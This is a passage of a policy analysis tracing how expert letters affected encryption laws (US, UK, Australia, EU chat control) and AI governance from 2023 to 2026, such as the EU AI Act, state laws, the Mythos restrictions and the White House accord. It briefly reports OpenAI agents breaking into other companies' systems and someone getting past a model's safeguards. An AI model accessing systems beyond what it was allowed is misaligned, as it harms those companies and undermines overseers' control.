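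In April 2016, Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, released a draft bill that would have required a company that received a court order to provide the data in readable form, or to give the technical help needed to obtain it in that form. The draft did not tell companies how to design their products, but a company offering end-to-end encryption could have complied only by changing its design.

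The senators never formally introduced the draft bill. Reuters reported in May that the White House had not supported it, that the CIA and the National Security Agency were ambivalent, and that the FBI had weakened the case for a law by opening the phone without Apple's help. Security experts had condemned the draft within hours of its release. Their criticism probably made the bill harder to support, but it was already unlikely to pass without the backing of the president or the main intelligence agencies.

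That December, a working group of two House committees concluded that "any measure that weakens encryption works against the national interest" and that companies and police should look for other ways to cooperate. These legislators had adopted the experts' position, which has mostly prevailed since. Senators introduced another access bill in 2020, but it did not pass.

End-to-end encryption received its strongest official endorsement in December 2024, when the federal cybersecurity agency CISA advised senior officials to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. Cryptographers had been giving that advice for years, but CISA acted after the Salt Typhoon intrusions, when Chinese hackers were inside the telephone networks.

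### Apple's scanning plan and Britain's unused power

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced its plan to scan photos on iPhones. The next day, privacy groups and security researchers published an open letter against it, and thousands of people signed within days. Programmers released the NeuralHash collisions on 18 August. Apple postponed the plan on 3 September.

*Bugs in Our Pockets* appeared in October, so it cannot have caused the postponement, but it may have contributed to Apple's later decision to drop the plan, which the company confirmed in December 2022. In August 2023, one of Apple's privacy executives explained the decision in a letter to a child-protection group. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves, and that scanning for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance. Both were among the main arguments in *Bugs in Our Pockets*.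 But customers had also reacted badly, and a company is more likely to explain itself with security arguments than with fears about sales.

The four grades describe official conduct, so Apple's decision to cancel does not fit them, but it still had consequences for governments. If Apple had gone ahead, officials could have pointed to a working system on a billion phones. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, Apple also announced Advanced Data Protection, an option that put end-to-end encryption on most data stored in iCloud.

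British legislators were then working on a bill that could require similar scanning. Sixty-eight security and privacy researchers wrote to oppose this in July 2023, and WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather leave Britain than weaken their encryption. The bill became law in October 2023 as the Online Safety Act. It lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse images, including in private messages.

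The government kept the power in the bill. In September a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue an order only where technically feasible and where the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Opponents took this as an admission that no such technology existed for encrypted messages, while the government said its policy had not changed.

Ofcom has not used the power against an encrypted service. The experts' letter ranks as *cited* because a minister answered it, but the threat of losing WhatsApp was at least as strong a reason for caution. The power is still in force, so a future regulator could approve a scanning tool without a new law from Parliament.

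### Australia's 2018 law

The cryptographers' clearest defeat was in Australia. In July 2017, when asked whether mathematics would prevent access to encrypted messages, Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull called the laws of mathematics commendable but said that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia".

Australia's Parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act on 6 December 2018, the last sitting day of the year. The opposition Labor Party had planned amendments but dropped them that evening, saying it did not want to leave the police without new powers over Christmas. The law lets agencies ask a company for voluntary help, order it to give help it can already give, or order it to build a new capability.

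During the consultations, technology companies and security researchers objected that a capability built for one suspect could endanger everyone. The drafters tried to address this in the bill by forbidding any order that would make a company build a "systemic weakness". Late amendments defined this as a weakness affecting a whole class of technology, and excluded weaknesses introduced selectively for a particular target.

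This change in wording responded to the experts but did not settle the technical dispute. If police switch on a hidden function for one suspect, a lawyer could call it selective, while an engineer could call it systemic because the function is in everyone's app. The grade is *text changed*, although the law's critics wanted Parliament to reject it.

The law has had less practical effect than its critics feared. In its early years, agencies reported relying overwhelmingly on voluntary requests. But those requests are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much companies agreed to do to avoid a compulsory order. In 2020 James Renwick, the official who reviewed Australia's security laws, proposed that an independent body with technical advisers approve the compulsory orders.

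Australia's speed helps explain why its policy differed from that of the United States. The government could pass a bill once the main opposition party gave in, and Australia had no large software industry that stood to lose export sales. Experts made much the same arguments in both countries.

### The British order to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act passed in November 2016. Section 253 allows the home secretary to issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to be able to assist with surveillance. The notice can cover the removal of encryption that the company itself applied. Parliament added safeguards after criticism from experts, companies and its own committees. The home secretary has to consider whether a notice is technically feasible and what it will cost, and a senior judge has to approve it.

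Parliament changed the text but kept the power. Critics then had no further public decision to write about, because the home secretary could use the power without announcing it. In the United States, critics had usually learned of a plan before it took effect.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data. Apple keeps the keys to most iCloud data and can open it under a lawful order, unless the user has switched on Advanced Data Protection. Apple stopped offering that feature to new British users the same month (Six Colors, *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand*, 2026). More than 100 organisations, companies and security experts asked the home secretary to withdraw the order. The government would neither confirm nor deny that the order existed, so it did not have to answer their request.

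The United States had more success in opposing Britain's demand to Apple. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review and expressed "grave concern", and President Trump compared the demand to something from China. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the Financial Times reported in October that the British government had withdrawn the first notice and issued a second aimed at British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's case because circumstances had changed.

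If the reports are correct, the order narrowed from users around the world to users in Britain. That would be a gain for people elsewhere, and American diplomacy is a much better explanation for the change than the experts' letter. The experts had warned that one country's demand would affect everyone's security, and American officials could use that argument on behalf of their own citizens.

Apple filed a second complaint, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal notified the campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International of it in summer 2026. On 19 November the tribunal confirmed in a public judgment that the government had given Apple a notice. Martin (2026) reported in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that this ended almost two years of official silence. The judges found that Britain's adversaries would learn nothing from the confirmation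 that they could not already find elsewhere. The judges based this finding partly on the American politicians' remarks and on newspaper reports that cited government sources.

The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the notice's contents remain secret. A hearing on the law should take place in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple argues that the Act may not give ministers power over the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires.

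A government spokesperson replied that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Apple can keep that ability only for accounts whose keys it holds, so a rule preserving existing access also prevents a company from improving its encryption. The spokesperson also said that elected governments and judges should decide such questions instead of company boards. This point is harder for the cryptographers to answer because it is about authority rather than engineering.

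The ruling has changed nothing for customers so far. New users in Britain still cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection, which remains available elsewhere. People who already had it can keep it for now, but Apple says they will eventually have to switch it off to keep using iCloud. As of late November, it had set no deadline. Commenting on the judgment on 3 December, Schneier (2026), in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*, noted that Apple had withdrawn the feature because of the order. The lawsuit forced the government to confirm the secret order, but the policy the experts opposed is still in force.

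### The CSA Regulation from 2022 to 2025

The European dispute has produced more visible changes to legislative text than any other. In November 2023 the European Parliament rejected the broad scanning orders in the Commission's proposal. It wanted scanning limited to particular suspects and ordered by a judge, with end-to-end encrypted messages exempt.

The scientists had published their first letter four months earlier, but others had already raised objections. That spring, the Council's own lawyers had concluded that scanning everyone's communications without suspicion would probably be unlawful. A study commissioned by Parliament's research service had also questioned whether the tools for detecting new images and grooming were accurate enough. Legislators could have based their position on the legal advice, the study or the letter.

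The governments took longer to agree. Several Council presidencies failed to find a majority for mandatory scanning. In October 2025 Germany came out against scanning without suspicion, and the Danish presidency cancelled a planned vote. The Council settled its position in November. As eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* describes, it left out mandatory detection orders, which several governments had worried would amount to blanket surveillance. Companies would be free to scan voluntarily.

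This was a partial success for the fourth scientists' letter, which had asked governments two months earlier to drop the mandatory scanning rules. Germany had heard from its own campaigners and lawyers as well as from scientists, and it was the largest country in a group that could block the law. The change was a political decision about voting weights, and the letter affected it at most indirectly.

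Dropping the orders also exposed a split between the Council and Parliament. Parliament would compel companies to scan suspects, while the Council would let companies scan everyone but compel none to do so. Paulic reports in *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* that Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner responsible, told Parliament in December that he was disappointed with the Council's version and preferred Parliament's. The scientists opposed all scanning without suspicion, so a voluntary scheme did not satisfy them.

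### The interim rules of 2026

Voluntary scanning needs its own legal basis because EU privacy law normally forbids companies from examining private messages. A temporary exemption from 2021 was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the attempt to extend it led to a confusing series of votes that year.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Parliament backs a limited extension to August 2027 | 458 for, 103 against |
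| 26 March | Parliament rejects the Commission's proposal to extend the exemption to April 2028 | 228 for, 311 against |
| 3 April | The exemption expires | No legal basis for scanning |
| 9 July | Parliament votes again, after a rare procedural move | 276 for, 314 against, but the rules go through |
| 23 July | The Council accepts Parliament's changes | New exemption until 3 April 2028 |

In the July vote, more members opposed the rules than supported them, but the rules still went ahead. At this second stage of EU lawmaking, Parliament can stop a text only with a majority of all its members, present or not. Tageblatt's *Keine Mehrheit für die Chatkontrolle* (2026) gives that threshold as 361 votes. The opponents had 314.

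Parliament also amended the rules to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. An amendment at this stage needs the same 361 votes, so protecting encryption must have had much wider support than rejecting scanning. Many members were evidently willing to let companies scan ordinary messages but not encrypted ones.

The Council could have refused the change, but it wanted the exemption back quickly. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France accepted the text but expressed "serious concern" about the exclusion, which it found too broadly worded. France did not want the EU to prejudge the work of an expert group that was preparing a plan for access to encrypted data. The result, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, is a *decision taken* on encryption, with an end date.

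The expiry of the ePrivacy derogation had made less difference than the votes suggested. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced on 4 April that they would keep scanning, although the law now forbade it.

### The permanent law and the talks in December

Negotiators from the Commission, the Council and Parliament had already reached a similar position on the permanent law. Meister (2026) published Council papers from May in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, showing that they had "provisionally agreed" to leave encrypted content out. Meister, who writes for the German news site netzpolitik.org, concluded that this would probably rule out client-side scanning as well.

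If the exclusion holds, it gives cryptographers what they have asked for since 2021. The evidence suggests that Parliament was responsible, since it had made the protection of encryption a condition for discussing scanning at all. According to a German diplomatic report from November, France described the exclusion as a concession by the governments to Parliament. The scientists' letters may have strengthened Parliament's position, which matched theirs on this point, but the remaining obstacle in negotiations was Parliament, which had a veto.

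Members of Parliament gave legal reasons more often than technical ones. Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator, told Rudl that courts would strike down any text allowing mass surveillance (*EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026). In June 2026 the Council's lawyers still objected that the latest compromise amounted to a general search of private communications, but saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content.

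The main dispute was still over private messages that lack end-to-end encryption. At their sixth political meeting, on 29 September, negotiators agreed only on the tasks of a new EU centre against child abuse. The Irish presidency of the Council had proposed "search plans", in which a company would apparently set out what detection technology it would use and how it would prevent errors. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that even German negotiators did not know what the term meant.

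The plans might have covered part of a service or, where possible, individual users. The Council wanted scanning to find no less abuse material than it does now, and feared that searching only suspects would find less. The scientists' argument about false alarms supports searching only suspects, but it does not resolve the Council's concern, because a narrower search can be more accurate and still miss more abuse material.

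The German report showed that the sides were still far apart. At least nine countries wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, and France and Hungary treated grooming as essential. Others wanted to allow searches only for known images. Parliament wanted searches limited to known images and particular users, with prior approval, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises. The presidency considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and talking to the leaders of its political groups, though it denied having contacted them.

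On 1 December the French outlet Contexte published a new proposal from the presidency. According to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), the German Bar Association warned that the proposal removed the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the voluntary scheme, and that this might let companies scan on the device before encryption. The scientists' fifth letter appeared on the same day. The exclusion that looked settled in June therefore still ranks only as *text changed*, and a presidency could propose changing the text back.

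EU governments' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a mandate for the final talks. That day, Reuter wrote that agreement at the next negotiating session, on 8 December, was far from certain. If the negotiators don't reach a deal, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 stays in force, so companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028.

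## What changed in AI policy

No company paused after the pause letter of March 2023. As of early December 2026, no government has imposed a pause on AI development or built a mechanism for pacing it. Governments have instead held summits, set up testing institutes, passed laws in Europe and three American states, and briefly forced two models off the market. Some of these steps came soon after expert statements, but they also came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which had already drawn ministers' attention to AI before the pause letter.

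### Officials who cited the 2023 statements

On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act answered the pause letter with a letter of their own. They disagreed with its more alarmist passages and did not support a pause, but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They promised rules for general-purpose models and asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a world summit.

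Officials quoted the one-sentence declaration of May 2023 more often. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that the alarm bells about AI were loudest from the people who had designed it. Von der Leyen read the sentence aloud in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 13 September, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, read it aloud in October. These clearly count as *cited*. Von der Leyen also proposed an international panel of scientists modelled on the one for climate change. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, though many others had suggested one by then.

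The declaration gave officials a sentence to quote, but company heads had already raised the same concern with governments in person. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak on 24 May 2023, six days before the declaration, and their joint statement with him mentioned existential threats. The week before that meeting, OpenAI's Sam Altman had told a Senate committee that the government should license powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites OpenAI's support for licensing as one sign that many policymakers were thinking about safety that year.

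### Bletchley, the safety institutes and Biden's order

In June 2023 Sunak announced that Britain would host an AI safety summit, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It did not mention extinction or commit them to slowing AI development. In his October speech, Sunak had quoted the experts' warning to justify studying AI, but he had also told the public not to lose sleep over the risk and said he was in no rush to regulate.

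Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models. The British one grew out of a £100 million taskforce announced in April 2023, after the pause letter but before the May declaration. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the American institute, access to major new models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both 2023 statements, led the international scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Peter Haas's theory predicts this kind of influence.

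The British and American AI safety institutes both still exist, so creating them counts as a *decision that lasted*, but their purpose has narrowed. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

In July 2023, the Biden administration persuaded seven companies to promise to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. Many of these promises covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The pause letter used almost the same threshold, but asked companies not to train such models rather than to test them. The similarity is weak evidence that the letter influenced the promises, since GPT-4 was then the obvious benchmark.

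Biden went further on 30 October with an executive order. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations (a hundred trillion trillion), and to share their safety test results. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself, and that a Mission: Impossible film about a rogue AI had added to his worries. Scientists had also briefed Biden, and the record does not distinguish their influence from the film's.

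President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still lists this among his achievements and calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". Biden's order therefore ranks as *decision taken*. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, so the order could last only if Biden's successor was willing to keep it.

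### The EU AI Act

The European rules have lasted because they are in a statute. The AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, about half of what the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies and restrict or recall a model.

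The legislators' list of possible systemic risks includes biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or that people fail to control. These are close to the risks the 2023 signatories feared. The twelve members replied directly to the pause letter with a promise to write rules for powerful models, which is the best official evidence that the letter affected the law.

Others had asked for such rules earlier or for different reasons. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, did not cover general-purpose models, and the Future of Life Institute had lobbied to include them well before it published the pause letter. National governments added them to their version of the text in December 2022. In April 2023 more than 50 experts, including Timnit Gebru, signed a paper from the AI Now Institute that also called for covering these models, mainly because of harms already happening.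 Gebru was one of the pause letter's best-known critics, so both supporters and critics of the letter pushed for the law to cover these models.

France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct in November 2023, partly to protect European AI companies. Parliament's negotiators resisted, and the two sides settled in December. The grade is *text changed* for the pause letter and *decision that lasted* for the law as a whole. Bengio then chaired the group that drafted the technical safety measures in the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that follow the code assess the risk of losing control of their models.

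### The pause letter's other requests

The pause letter also listed measures for governments to take during the pause. Several of these have been adopted in at least one jurisdiction, although the pause has not happened.

| Request in the pause letter | Closest government measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A moratorium if the labs would not pause | None | No government has imposed one |
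| Tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power | Reporting rules in Biden's order | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Regulators dedicated to AI | The European AI Office, set up in 2024 | Operating |
| Marks that identify AI-made content | Labelling duties in the EU AI Act | Law, taking effect in stages |
| Public money for safety research | Britain's testing institute | Operating under its new name |

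A single government could adopt any of the last four measures, and none required a company to stop work. They were also common proposals by 2023, so the letter may have helped popularise them without being the reason any government acted.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The Center for AI Safety organised the May 2023 declaration, and its lobbying arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

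Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, that September. It applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model escaping their control, and report serious incidents to the state. They may not retaliate against staff who warn of catastrophic danger.

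The last of these rules resembles the request in the 2024 "right to warn" letter. Newsom's advisers had also recommended it, so the staff letter can account for only part of this change. SB 53 omits SB 1047's power to make a company shut a model down.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors wanted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped this ban before she signed the act in December. The final law is close to California's and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's legislature had just passed a bill on frontier models when a federal proposal appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

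President Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones (Rubin, Gass et al., 2025, *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later.

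### The June 2026 order

Trump's policy began to change in spring 2026, months before company staff published *Pacing the Frontier*. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. Fortune (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks, and that plans for a new directive followed.

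The president first delayed the order, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a slimmer version on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. This does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

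Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the review period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a major developer could decline to take part. It also saw a shift from the safety concerns of Biden's order, such as whether a model shares human values, to security concerns such as cyberattacks. Trump's order does not mention extinction or losing control of AI. The 2023 statements had no visible influence on it, and the staff statement came later.

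### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It used export controls, the same kind of law that had restricted encryption in the 1990s. Officials had first asked Anthropic to hold back its newest models, without success, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone.

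Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, mainly by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

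Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports two other explanations in circulation. One is that Anthropic had allegedly shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. The other is that the administration was escalating its quarrel with Anthropic over military use of its models. None of the three explanations involves an expert statement.

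The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the directive on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request. The Center for American Progress called the result "de facto licensing".

This is the closest any government has come to halting frontier AI, but it fell well short of the pause that the 2023 signatories wanted. It restricted who could use two finished models, while Anthropic and its competitors could keep training new ones. Chatham House objected that controls imposed just before release do not slow frontier development. But the episode shows that an administration opposed to regulation could stop a product within hours when it saw a security threat. That makes it harder for officials to argue that they lack the means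 to restrain a company.

### From the break-ins to the White House accord

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents were disclosed a week before the staff statement, and Washington was already drafting legislation. This order of events limits what the disclosure or the statement could have caused.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals Mythos's hacking abilities |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary access |
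| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a global pause |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents broke into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs |
| 23 July | Members of the House introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 28 July | Company staff publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Early September | Lawmakers from three states ask the labs to agree on pacing |
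| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development |
| 19 September | Trump announces an "AI Force" |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House |
| 3 November | Midterm elections |
| 3 December | The companies and officials set deadlines for the accord |

The state lawmakers came closest to repeating the staff's request. In their letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the main sponsors of the three state laws wrote that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They wanted the labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with outside bodies checking compliance. The wording suggests that they had both the staff statement and the summer's incidents in mind. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office quotes them calling the models' recent behaviour a "warning shot".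 They were asking companies for a voluntary agreement and had no power to impose one on the whole industry.

After Amodei's essay, Trump addressed AI incidents but did not limit the speed of development. 凤凰网 reported that when he announced the AI Force, he promised to do nothing that might stifle progress and said the new body would coordinate the response when AI systems went out of control. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", apparently the same body under a new name. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and its task is to keep America in the lead. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that the president had not said what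 powers it would have.

The accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", came in between. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and give the auditors' reports to a committee of each company's board. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the signatories left open whether to turn these steps into law later. Amodei said at the event that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

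On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. One aim of the controls, quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes the break-ins almost exactly. The accord meets a small part of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories' request for closer oversight of AI, but no party to it agreed to limit the speed of development or to build the tools for doing so. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors.

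### The bills before Congress

Congress has passed none of the frontier AI bills before it. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their safety bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), and Republican John Kennedy was preparing a bill that would require a "kill switch". Senators told reporters that none of these bills was moving (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

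By 4 December there were three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
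| Who tests the models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Meet government safety standards | Get approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Direct limits on the pace of development | Yes, at the regulator's discretion | No | No |

House members introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had released a draft of a similar bill in June after months of negotiation. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had moved her to support it, the Institute for Law & AI reports. So neither the break-ins nor the staff statement can have prompted the bill.

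The original was also meant to replace differing state rules with a single national standard, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. A coalition of advocacy groups, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, had asked Congress for this in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, along with binding standards and compulsory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. The people behind the 2023 statements were therefore still influencing the debate, but as lobbyists, and with newer evidence than the signatures they had collected.

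The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with pacing. It would let CAISI, the renamed American testing institute, impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to model development, which could include computing power. CAISI could also require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Department could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other rules would start 18 months after the bill passed, or in July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The bill is still a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter.

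Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to a November article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill lists precursors, which the superintelligence statement of October 2025 did not. The bill closely resembles the statement, but Sanders has campaigned on the power of technology companies for years. The bill has not become law.

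### Britain and China

Britain is again seeking international agreement on AI, as it did at Bletchley. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI, in a speech the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which was also the staff signatories' main worry. The compact is only a proposal so far. Its disclosure and checks would help governments verify a slowdown but would not commit anyone to one.

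China's government has asked for international rules without offering to slow down. It signed the Bletchley declaration, and in July 2025 it published a plan for global AI governance and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The plan combines safety with faster adoption and wider access for poorer countries. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have needed a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, largely to control what the chatbots say about politics. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

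This weakens the claim that nobody in Beijing would discuss AI risk, but it does not show that China would agree to limit its own companies. No American government has yet tested whether it would by offering a mutual slowdown.

### Weighing statements against other causes

The cyber abilities of new models are the most likely cause of the changes in American policy in 2026. They came before the June order, the restrictions on Anthropic and Trahan's change of mind, and people involved in each case gave them as the reason, although the reason for the restrictions is disputed. Officials could also check these abilities, as they could Blaze's attack on Clipper. Mythos found flaws in real software, and a bank or an intelligence agency could worry about those without accepting any theory of extinction.

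The break-ins probably helped prompt the measures that followed in September. Trump described the AI Force as a response to AI systems going out of control, and the companies' promises concern models entering systems without permission. Public pressure also contributed. The White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and the companies signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections. Garekar had reported earlier that month that lawmakers were under growing pressure to act as public opinion of AI and data centres worsened.

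Public opinion explains why governments acted better than it explains which measures they chose. In a Quinnipiac poll described in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails and 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Almost any measure, from a voluntary audit to a ban, would satisfy a demand for guardrails. A Pew Research Center poll in August found that job losses were among people's main worries, but none of the three frontier bills is mainly about jobs.

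The influence of *Pacing the Frontier* is easiest to see in the idea of limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. A break-in gives lawmakers a reason to demand better containment, audits and liability, but it does not by itself suggest such a limit. The idea was prominent in the staff statement, then in the state lawmakers' letter and the SAFE AI Act. But Amodei's essay and the AI Futures Project's detailed proposals appeared in between, and the bill's drafters could have taken the idea from either. The statement rates as *cited* because Congressman Josh Gottheimer used the employees' warnings. The pacing clause would raise it to *text changed* if wording in an unintroduced draft counts, which is a generous assumption.
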